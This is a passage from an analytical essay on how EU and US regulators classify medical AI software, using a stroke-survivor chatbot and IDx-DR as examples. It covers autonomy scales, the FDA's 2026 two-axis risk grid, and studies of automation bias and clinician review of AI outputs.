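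The FDA has also softened its position on risk scores. It will not enforce the rules against a program that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and blood test results to predict future cardiovascular events for a professional. Such a program does need review before sale if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours or relies on genetic variants with no established relevance to the recommendation. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the guidance gives no cut-off between 24 hours and the unspecified future.

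In 2022 the FDA excluded time-critical software under the third condition, which critics said had no basis in the statute. In its 2026 guidance, the agency rests most of the argument on the fourth condition, because a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review a recommendation independently. This brings back part of what the IMDRF's severity scale measures, although the statute does not mention severity. The FDA largely assumes that clinicians with more time will check the recommendations, but whether they do is an empirical question.

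### A chatbot for stroke survivors under both systems

Marsfeldt and colleagues studied how design choices affect the EU classification of a chatbot that hospitals would give to stroke survivors at discharge. The chatbot would answer health questions, collect recovery questionnaires and encourage patients to follow their treatment. Two researchers in human-computer interaction assessed the options, and four legal scholars reviewed the assessments in three rounds. The results are expert interpretations of the law, and a notified body could disagree.

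The table compares their readings with the likely results in the United States, which are based on the American rules above, not on any FDA decision about such a chatbot.

| What the chatbot does | EU result | Likely US result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the general public wellness tips | Not a device | Not a device |
| Explains stroke to patients as part of their follow-up care | Probably a device, arguably class I | Probably not a device |
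| Assesses a patient's symptoms and advises whether to seek care | At least IIa | Device, perhaps with enforcement discretion |
| Gives clinicians a score they can check against the answers | Probably class I | Not a device if it meets all four conditions |
| Interprets the score for the patient | Usually IIa or higher | Probably a device |
| Alerts a clinician to answers about suicide | Probably IIb | Device |
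| Counsels a suicidal patient on its own | Possibly III | Device, probably needing De Novo or premarket approval |

In Europe, small differences in wording can change whether a chatbot counts as a medical device. Suppose a patient asks whether to take an anticoagulant in the morning. If the chatbot replies that the medical record lists noon, it is only displaying stored information. If it replies "No, you are supposed to take that at noon", it is correcting the patient's treatment, which may make it a medical device. The study also contrasts stating that facial drooping may indicate a stroke with advising a user who has this symptom to seek emergency care. The advice could amount to triage if the maker designed the chatbot to assess reported symptoms. A general suggestion to see a doctor does not amount to triage.

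Regulation also depends on who uses the software's output. A chatbot that collects questionnaires only for a research registry is not a device, because the answers do not affect any individual's care. If the answers go to the patient's clinician, the regulation applies, and the class depends on how much the software interprets them. Patient-facing versions are generally in a higher class because patients are less able to judge a score. Software that supports treatment decisions is at least class IIa even with a clinician involved, though the clinician's involvement can keep it out of a higher class.

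A maker that asks patients about suicide and ignores their answers could be liable for foreseeable harm. Showing a helpline number generally leaves the product's legal status unchanged, but automatically alerting a clinician probably puts it in class IIb, which brings much more regulation. Makers therefore have an incentive to avoid the safeguard that involves a professional fastest. The study's argument for IIb is that the answers are critical health parameters. This is debatable, since the Coordination Group's examples of vital parameters are bodily functions and measurements such as heart rate and blood gases. The matrix also gives class IIb, because the alert drives a decision in a critical situation.

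In the United States, a chatbot that advises patients cannot meet the third condition, which covers only recommendations to health professionals, and the 2026 guidance contains no new policy for patient-facing tools. The FDA exercises enforcement discretion over some symptom checkers, but Covington describes the boundary between these and regulated patient decision support as unsettled. If the chatbot displayed blood pressure estimates from a watch as a wellness feature, separate FDA guidance issued the same day would let it suggest that a professional's evaluation may help, but not tell the user that the reading was abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this restriction to confuse people.

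The two systems also differ on products that combine functions. American law treats each function separately, so the patient education can stay unregulated even when an alert in the same product is regulated. In the EU, the riskiest function sets the class of an integrated system. Marsfeldt and colleagues suggest moving the medical functions into a separate certified module that the rest of the chatbot calls when needed, but they warn that regulators may reject a separation that does not reflect actual use.

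Using a generative model does not by itself change a chatbot's European risk class, but it makes the evidence for that class harder to produce. A manufacturer can review all of a scripted chatbot's replies in advance, but cannot do so when a language model composes them. Prof. Valmed, which the study describes as the first chatbot certified in class IIb, retrieves its answers from a controlled database. The researchers knew of no purely generative chatbot certified under the regulation in any class.

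## Autonomy as a separate scale, and the FDA's 2026 grid

The 2014 matrix has no separate factor for whether a person decides what happens after the software produces its output. Its highest level of significance covers both software that treats a patient and software that diagnoses a disease, because the output of either leads to immediate action. One program at this level might read a brain scan and report a blocked vessel to a doctor, who can compare the report with the scan and the patient's symptoms. Another might run on a phone and tell an insulin pump how much to deliver every few minutes, with nobody checking the instructions before the pump carries them out.

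Regulators have partly filled this gap through the EU's Rule 22 for closed-loop systems and the IMDRF's 2025 request that manufacturers describe how independently their software operates, but neither provides a scale of autonomy.

### Significance, directiveness and autonomy

Significance is how much an output determines a decision. Directiveness is how strongly the output steers its reader toward a particular action, regardless of wording. Autonomy is how much the system does without a person deciding or approving.

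The stroke program can change in one respect but not the others. If it reports that a blockage is likely, the finding may determine the treatment, but the doctor still has to work out what to do. If it adds "start clot-dissolving treatment now", it becomes more directive, though the doctor still decides. If the hospital then lets the program send the order to the pharmacy without a doctor's approval, it becomes more autonomous.

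Other products combine the three properties differently. A blood glucose meter displays a number and recommends nothing, but the number often determines how much insulin a person takes. A pop-up telling a doctor to order a vitamin D test is highly directive, but it has little effect if doctors routinely dismiss it. A program that books routine check-ups overnight is autonomous, but a phone call is usually enough to fix a mistake.

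### Scales of autonomy

Most autonomy scales descend from one that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. At the first of its ten steps, the person does everything, and at the tenth, the computer decides and acts without having to tell anyone. The most useful distinction for medicine is between step five, where the computer acts if a person approves, and step six, where it acts unless a person stops it in time. If a doctor is too busy to respond, the computer doesn't act at step five but does at step six.

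The best-known descendant is the scale for cars from the engineering body SAE International, which runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the driver can look away but has to take over on request. At level 4 the car can operate without a driver only under the conditions its makers designed it for, such as certain streets in good weather. Level 5 removes that restriction. The level alone is a poor guide to danger, because a level 4 shuttle moving at walking pace around a campus may be safer than a level 2 car on a motorway.

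Surgical robotics borrowed the idea of autonomy levels from driving. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a scale from 0 to 5 and a 2017 technical report that breaks autonomy into four functions: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. Most surgical robots that the FDA has cleared are still at level 1, according to *Convergence of need technology and culture driving the era of physical AI*. At that level, the surgeon performs all four functions, and the robot helps by filtering out hand tremor or keeping instruments out of forbidden areas.

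In 2020 Danielle Bitterman and colleagues adapted the driving levels to medical AI in general. *When Doctors and AI Interact* lists their five levels as data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. Such a scale could help divide responsibility, with more of it moving from the doctor to the designer as automation increases. *When Doctors and AI Interact* objects that an algorithm's autonomy is hard to define, because the algorithm depends on the many people who shaped its instructions. This matters for deciding whom to blame, but much less for grading risk, because a patient who receives an unchecked output is equally exposed however many engineers contributed to it.

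A scale for medical agents appeared in July 2026. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, propose three levels:

- At level 1, assisted autonomy, the agent answers queries or drafts reports, and a clinician confirms every decision.
- At level 2, cooperative autonomy, the agent breaks a task into parts and chooses its own tools, but a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them.
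- At level 3, fully autonomous operation, the agent runs a whole workflow, from checking image quality to diagnosis, reporting and scheduling follow-up, and calls on a person only for exceptions.

The survey finds that no current system fully reaches level 3.

*Agentic systems in computational pathology* uses a different scale, levels 0 to 3 from Gao and colleagues, which tracks how much planning the system does. At level 1 a system executes a task that a person specified, at level 2 it works out the subtasks for each case, and at level 3 it generates hypotheses or methods. The levels of Zhu and colleagues have similar numbers but depend largely on what the clinician still reviews. An agent that invents hypotheses for a scientist to check would be at level 3 on Gao's scale but no higher than level 2 on Zhu's.

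For this reason, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* argues against using a single label for clinical robots. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can do, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without input, and who approves, overrides and answers for it. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, by contrast, assigns a relative risk to each level, starting with "minimal" for tools under full human control and "very low" for assistive ones. Those ratings are plausible if the task stays the same as autonomy increases, but they are less useful for comparing different tasks.

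### IDx-DR, an autonomous device in a moderate class

IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised through the De Novo route in April 2018, is highly autonomous but performs a limited task. It examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the eye's blood vessels that can cause blindness. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains that "autonomous" here means no physician reviews the images at the point of care. The system identifies patients who should see a specialist, who then makes the final diagnosis.

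*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* enrolled 900 people at primary care clinics who had diabetes but no history of retinopathy. The AI system's operators had completed a standard training course. For comparison, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic photographs and cross-sectional scans of the retina, and a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded the disease. The trial counted disease as more than mild if at least one eye reached level 35 on an established severity scale or had diabetic swelling at the centre of the retina. By this standard, 198 people had more than mild disease, or 23.8% of those analysed.

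The system detected 87.2% of these cases, above the 85% target the researchers had set in advance. It correctly cleared 90.7% of people without such disease, against a target of 82.5%, and obtained usable images from 96.1% of participants. The detection rate was fairly close to its target, and its 95% confidence interval (81.8% to 91.2%) included values below 85%.

At these rates, 1,000 similar patients with usable images would include 238 with more than mild disease. The system would refer about 208 of them and miss 30. It would also unnecessarily refer about 71 of the other 762. Roughly one negative result in 24 would be wrong, and no doctor at the clinic would be checking the results.

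The FDA nonetheless put IDx-DR in class II, its middle class. In Europe, the system has a CE mark as a class IIa device, according to *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*. That is one class lower than the Coordination Group's table would suggest for software that diagnoses a serious condition. The difference is probably because the mark dates from older EU rules, which had no equivalent of Rule 11.

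The moderate class makes sense because the task is narrow. IDx-DR answers one question about one disease, and its answer leads to a referral, not an operation. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so a missed case may be caught at the next screening. The trial could also test the system on the kinds of patients and images it would later be used on. A chatbot that discusses any symptom with a doctor present is less autonomous, but no trial of 900 people could cover its possible inputs as thoroughly.

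IDx-DR is also hard to place on the scales for agents. It is at most level 1 on Gao's scale, because people specified its task completely. It does not fit any of Zhu and colleagues' levels. Levels 1 and 2 require a clinician to confirm the system's reading of the image, which no clinician does for IDx-DR, and IDx-DR performs only part of the workflow that defines level 3.

### The four steps and the consequence axis

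The FDA's discussion paper of 18 August 2026 puts autonomy and directiveness on the same axis. The paper is not draft or final guidance and does not change any policy. The FDA also leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses. The grid applies only to functions that are already medical devices.

The first axis describes a function's activity. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives its four positions:

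1. Informational, non-directive. One example is a score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event.
2. Informational, action-directing. One example is a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
3. Action-taking, supervised by a health professional.
4. Action-taking, fully autonomous.

Taking action includes prescribing a drug, starting a set of clinical orders and assigning a clinical diagnosis. Including diagnosis brings back part of the problem with the 2014 matrix, because a diagnosis changes nothing in the patient's body until someone acts on it. It also makes IDx-DR hard to place, because the device could count as fully autonomous action, since it decides without a doctor that a patient has more than mild disease, or as action-directing information, since it only recommends a referral.

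The second axis describes the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The agency's examples compare functions that differ mainly on this axis, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions. The last column of the table applies the IMDRF's 2014 definitions to the same functions.

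| Function | Activity in the 2026 grid | Consequences in the 2026 grid | Likely 2014 category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Informational | Low | I |
| Advises whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain | Informational | High | III |
| Advises how to adjust basal insulin | Informational | High | II, or III for unsupported patients |
| Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Action-taking | Lower than for stroke | II or III |
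| Starts orders for clot-dissolving treatment in stroke | Action-taking | Higher than for strep throat | IV |

The two schemes largely agree about which functions deserve the most attention. They differ mainly on insulin. Basal insulin is the long-acting dose that keeps blood sugar steady between meals and overnight. The IMDRF's nearest example is its calculator for mealtime doses, which it placed only in category II because diabetes is not normally time-critical. In its grid, the FDA considers what a wrong dose could do, and too much insulin can leave a person unconscious within hours.

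The grid's clearest improvement is probably that it grades the harm from an error instead of the patient's condition. A mild headache is a non-serious condition, so an app that suggests painkillers for it would be in category I of the 2014 matrix. But if the app recommends ten times the safe dose of paracetamol, the overdose can destroy the patient's liver. The 2014 matrix works reasonably well when the severity of an error matches the severity of the condition, as it often does.

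The grid also separates the two programs described at the start of this section. Under the 2014 matrix, software that diagnoses an acute stroke is in category IV whether it reports to a doctor or orders the treatment itself. On the grid's activity axis, a program that only reports its finding for a doctor to consider could be three steps below one that orders treatment without a doctor.

### Disclaimers, patients and long conversations

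The FDA treats directiveness as a continuum and judges an output by what it does, so manufacturers should not be able to get a lower position on the activity axis just by choosing softer words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids "should" and "recommend". For example, "people with your readings usually raise their evening dose by two units" is not phrased as an instruction, but a patient would know from it what to do. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make the sentence less directive.

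The FDA is also considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk, because patients may be unable to tell that an output is wrong. It asks a similar question about functions used by generalists instead of specialists. For example, if a family doctor who couldn't read a retinal photograph approved each IDx-DR result, the device would be nominally supervised, but the doctor would catch few errors.

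The agency has the same concern about laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing. According to Crowell & Moring, it may place such functions higher on the consequence axis even though they do not direct any action. For example, a person who sees a plausible but wrong number on a glucose meter usually cannot detect the mistake without a second measurement.

Conversations are difficult to place on the grid because their position can change from one message to the next. A parent might ask a chatbot what causes fevers in small children, then mention the child's age and temperature, and finally ask whether a visit to the doctor can wait until morning. The first answer could come from an encyclopedia, but the last directs an action, and a mistake could be very serious. The FDA is therefore considering judging such products by the realistic course of a whole conversation. This would prevent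 a manufacturer from relying on the harmless first reply, but it would make the product's position depend on what users tend to ask, which the manufacturer may not know before release.

For functions that decide how urgently someone needs care, the agency is considering both the error of sending too few people to hospital, which delays treatment, and that of sending too many, which leads to unnecessary care, cost and anxiety. Hall Render adds that sending too many can reduce trust over time. People who have learned to ignore a tool's warnings may stay at home when they are in danger.

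Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about chest pain, and 30 of them are having a heart attack. If the chatbot sends everyone to an emergency department, it misses no heart attacks but causes 970 unnecessary visits. If a stricter version sends 200 people, including 27 of the 30, it avoids 797 of those visits but misses three heart attacks. These figures are invented, but any such tool involves this trade-off. Both versions do the same job and could have the same worst outcome, so they might well get the same position on the consequence axis. A single position therefore cannot show how the maker resolved the trade-off.

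### Does activity measure the probability of harm?

The grid resembles the standard definition of risk as probability combined with severity, and Lenz (2026) reads it this way in *Regulating a Moving Target*. As a function becomes more autonomous, people oversee it less, so a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. The consequence axis measures how severe that harm would be.

This reading can be tested by separating the probability into three factors:

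probability of harm per output = e × a × h

Here e is the probability that the output is wrong, a is the probability that a wrong output leads to an action, and h is the probability that this action harms the patient. The activity axis ranks functions mostly by a. Directive wording increases a because more readers will follow the output, and full autonomy sets a to 1 because no reader can decline to follow it. This is a good reason to put directiveness and autonomy on the same axis, even though they are different properties.

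But autonomy does not determine e. Suppose a supervised program is wrong once in 20 outputs and the clinician stops three of every four mistakes, so one output in 80 leads to a wrong action. If an autonomous program with a narrower task is wrong once in 200 outputs, it leads to a wrong action less than half as often, even with no clinician to stop its mistakes. The grid would still put it further along the activity axis. That axis also does not measure how many patients a program handles. An unsupervised program may handle far more, so its total harm could be larger even if each output is safer.

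Lenz's reading works better if it refers to the probability of harm given that the output is wrong. A regulator choosing how much evidence to demand does not yet know the error rate, and in 2025 the IMDRF recommended that when nobody can estimate the probability of software failure, it should be assumed that the software will fail. If the error rate e is set to 1, the activity axis does rank functions roughly by their probability of harm. Testing must then establish the actual error rate, and the discussion paper proposes a separate assessment of the device's competence for this purpose.

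The FDA's treatment of patients and measurements fits this reading less well. A patient who cannot recognise a wrong output is more likely to act on it, which increases *a*, but the resulting harm is no more severe. Yet the agency is considering moving patient-facing functions and measurements up the consequence axis, which is supposed to describe the harm once someone has relied on the output. The two axes therefore overlap, and one reviewer could count the same weakness once while another counts it twice.

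### Comments on the grid

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments came in, with competing advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, called the two-axis structure "a meaningful conceptual advance" but objected to several parts of it.

The Chamber first objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a product on either axis. It accepts that a disclaimer does not make an output less directive, but wants the agency to explain what does affect directiveness, with worked examples from different fields of medicine. On the consequence axis, a one-unit error in advice on basal insulin may have no effect, while a tenfold error can kill, and a reviewer has to decide which error to grade.

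Lenz raises the related problem that the paper does not discuss how to write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. A maker normally writes requirements during design and judges test results against them. Without them, it is unclear which outputs are wrong, and the consequence axis depends on knowing that.

These are strong objections, though more detailed definitions might help less than the Chamber hopes. The IMDRF defined its three levels of significance in some detail, and its own examples still fit them poorly. Worked examples would probably be more useful, as long as the FDA explains the reasoning behind each one.

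Another objection, from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, is that makers will design products around regulatory boundaries instead of risks if a small difference in how they describe a product leads to a large difference in their obligations. European law already creates this incentive for the chatbot that hospitals would give to stroke survivors after discharge. If the chatbot asks patients about suicide, its maker can probably avoid class IIb by having it show a helpline number instead of alerting a clinician.

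Treating directiveness as a continuum avoids such boundaries in risk assessment, but some will return when the agency decides what each product needs. It can increase the number of test cases gradually with risk, but it must either require a clinical study or not. The agency could change several smaller requirements at different points on the grid, so that no single boundary matters much.

Commenters also disagree about how the grid should relate to the legal classes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not explain how the grid corresponds to classes I, II and III, or how much scrutiny products in each region would face. The Chamber also wants clarity but does not want the grid to become a classification system in practice. It wants the FDA to use the grid to decide what evidence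 a product needs, and to leave the product's class and regulatory route to existing law.

The Chamber's view fits American law better, because a device's place on the grid does not determine which controls it needs or whether it has a predicate. IDx-DR is fully autonomous but still in class II because the FDA found that special controls were enough. Covington's request for clarity about scrutiny remains reasonable, because a developer cannot budget for a coloured region with no requirements attached.

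The grid also does not determine whether a function is a device. The cardiovascular risk score at the bottom of the activity axis closely resembles software that the FDA said in January it would not regulate when professionals use it. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper uses ideas from the rules on clinical decision support, such as whether the user can independently evaluate an output, but that the two frameworks do not match exactly. A company could therefore find a place on the grid for a product to which the grid does not apply.

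Hardly any authorised products are available to test the scheme on. Innolitics cites one possible case, a product from UpDoc that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision and received clearance in December 2025. According to Innolitics, the product converses with the patient, but its decisions follow a fixed protocol. That may explain why a spokesperson for the US health department, quoted by MedTech Dive, did not count it as a generative AI device. The fixed protocol also makes the product much easier to grade than one whose model chooses the treatment.

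The Chamber's last objection to the grid is that patient-facing functions should not automatically count as riskier. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The activity axis already separates these, since the second is far more directive. The Chamber also wants the consequence axis to reflect whether a qualified person reviews the output. This would count the same review twice, because the activity axis already accounts for supervision.

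Health care providers are more concerned with who is responsible when an output is wrong. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The maker of IDx-DR already accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional, but no doctor reviews that system's readings at the clinic. On the grid's third step, a health professional does supervise the software. This step ranks below full autonomy on the assumption that the professional will notice when the software is wrong.

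## Whether human review makes an output less risky

Software usually gets a lower tier if a person reads its output before acting on it. The 2014 matrix, the American exemption for decision support and the 2026 grid all make some allowance of this kind. The argument for it has four premises:

1. The reader has time to check the output.
2. The reader knows enough to judge it.
3. The reader can see the basis for it.
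4. The reader rejects it when it is wrong.

A reviewer who has time, knows the subject and can see the reasons for an output can still accept a mistake. One cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable, so no single study can establish how well review works.

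### The arithmetic of review

Review can also introduce errors, because a reviewer sometimes replaces a correct output with a wrong one. Let e be the probability that an output is wrong, c the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Then

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Suppose 100 of a program's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong outputs but introduces errors into 2% of the correct ones. That leaves 40 of the original errors and adds 18 new ones, for a total of 58.

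If the developer improves the program until only 20 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, the same reviewer leaves 8 of those errors and adds about 20, so the total rises from 20 to about 28. Review reduces the number of errors only if e is greater than f/(c + f), which is about 3.2% for this reviewer. Below that rate, review can still reduce harm if the errors it removes are worse than the ones it adds. With 20 errors in 1,000, the removed errors would have to be more than about 1.6 times as harmful, on average, as the added ones.

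Few studies report both c and f, but *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) includes enough counts to calculate them. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model that looks up and cites guidelines and a textbook, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 of their own errors and abandoned 23 correct answers. These counts imply the following totals.

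| Physician's final answer | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

CORA was wrong in 92 cases, or 12.5%, and the physicians avoided its error in 31 of them (c = 34%). The physicians were wrong in 67 of the 644 cases that CORA got right (f = 10%), mostly because they kept their own wrong answer. In total, the physicians using CORA made 128 errors, compared with 92 for CORA alone. At these rates, review would reduce errors only if the model were wrong more than about 24% of the time.

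### Time and knowledge

The FDA is particularly concerned about automation bias in clinicians who must act quickly. Cooley points out that the agency still supports its concern about this bias with a single article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004. Newer medical studies provide much better evidence, though they also suggest that haste is only part of the problem.

Even routine checking takes time. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that clinicians in a simulation needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts and objective time savings were inconsistent. A hospital that buys such software to save time therefore has a reason to allow less checking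 than the drafts need.

More time does not help a reviewer who doesn't know the answer. In 44 of the 61 cases where CORA's error survived, the physician's own first answer had also been wrong. In the other 17, the physician had been right but deferred to CORA. More errors survived because physicians didn't know the answer than because they deferred, at least among physicians who had to commit to an answer first.

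People who know less can gain the most from AI but are also less able to catch its mistakes. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* describes a randomised trial of 68 students, who identified the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time with a language model and 32.4% without. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that students benefited most where their own accuracy was lowest, but did not appear to distinguish reliably between helpful and harmful advice.

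Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study led by Orson Xu in which nearly 800 people, from lay users to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its answers. The explanations improved lay users' accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy did not change much, even when the AI gave them bad advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did.

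### Seeing the basis of an output

The American exemption for decision support assumes that professionals can judge a recommendation better if they can see its basis. Chanda and colleagues tested something close to this by asking physicians whether each passage that CORA cited supported its answer.

In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for CORA in the citations kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought at least one citation supported CORA kept it in only 8 of 23. Citations that seemed supportive also raised the share of physicians who adopted correct advice after an initial mistake, from 34% to 76.9%. The danger comes from passages that discuss the right disease or drug but do not establish the answer.

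These numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations experimentally. The questions on which CORA's wrong answers looked better supported may also have been harder. Still, showing sources, as the law encourages, could make some of a product's errors more persuasive.

Other kinds of explanation have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A risk score from a published formula meets that condition because a doctor can recalculate it, but a fluent paragraph arguing for a diagnosis often does not.

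### Whether doctors reject wrong outputs

Researchers can study automation bias most directly by giving doctors deliberately wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the group with error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

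The effect on a doctor who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger than the effect the trial measured. Half of the cases contained no inserted error, and only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. But every participant had access to AI advice, so the trial does not show whether flawed advice is worse than no AI advice.

Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough to make their review reliable. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures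 were 82.3% and 45.5%. *Augmentation or erosion* warns against generalising these figures to practice because the researchers simulated the AI.

Doctors did better with automated readings of electrocardiograms. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted incorrect diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases, which implies that they rejected the rest. Even so, 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drug treatment.

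*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn from their patients' outcomes that a system is unreliable, in two experiments with 223 physicians. An AI had supposedly labelled 60 fictitious patients as highly or barely sensitive to a drug, but the labels were meaningless. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

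In the first experiment, the drug worked equally well for everyone. Physicians gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and rated it more effective for the first group. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, but physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for one group and 47 for the other. Because the disease was invented, they had no medical knowledge to check the label against, so some initial deference was reasonable, but they should have changed their minds after seeing the recoveries.

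Doctors may also have a legal reason to agree with the software. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* asked people to judge a fictional physician who had accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on a chemotherapy dose before the patient came to harm. As the title indicates, following the advice can reduce the physician's liability. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who reject AI advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If so, courts may discourage doctors from overruling software, even where a regulator relies on them to do so.

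### Doctors, models and the two together

Most trials measure whether AI improves a doctor's performance. But the case for putting supervised software in a lower risk tier depends on whether the doctor and software together perform better than the software alone.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

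*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of closer collaboration with 70 clinicians, in which the AI compared its assessment with the clinician's and commented on where they disagreed. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when the clinician did, compared with 75% when clinicians used conventional resources. Neither arrangement was significantly more or less accurate than the AI alone.

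Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed 8,723 judgements of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. They scored each stated probability by how close it was to the truth. In all six, clinicians with AI did better on average than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone, by a small margin of 0.014 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1.

People can also improve a model's results. Khosravi and Huo contrast the clinical data with a coding benchmark on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of the tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and the two together solved 31.11%. Reviewers are most useful when they can do things that the software can't. The medical trials somewhat understate what people contribute, because they give the model a case that someone has already written up. In a clinic, someone has to examine the patient and notice what belongs in the description.

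### Lay users

Patients often have to supply that description themselves. An Oxford-led team (Bean and others, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 members of the public to handle medical scenarios with or without a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models alone identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%.

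Failed review cannot explain the whole gap. The models tested alone received the full scenario, whereas users described it in their own words and could leave out important details. Either way, a regulator can learn little from testing the model alone about what a patient will conclude from it.

Those models are now old, and tests of newer ones have mostly left out real users. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave scripted messages from four imaginary patients to three models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. One patient reported vomiting and suspected food poisoning. None of the models' first replies included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines, although the patient had diabetes and had skipped insulin, which can be fatal. A patient who doesn't realise that the insulin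 matters has no reason to reject advice about bland food.

A short instruction to ask the most urgent questions first eliminated the premature advice in all 12 conversations. The result is encouraging, but it does not show whether patients can check the model's advice.

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency for 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much for 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. The test's format may have contributed to the errors. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time with exam-style questions and 70.1% with natural messages. Even with natural messages, patients would still have many errors to catch. *CARE-Bench* also cites a national survey that rated the health literacy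 of 36% of American adults as basic or below.

### Designing better review

Defenders of human oversight can fairly reply that many of these studies tested poor versions of it. One improvement is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* notes that this reduces over-reliance, and Xu's study found that even physicians deferred more when the AI's recommendation came first.

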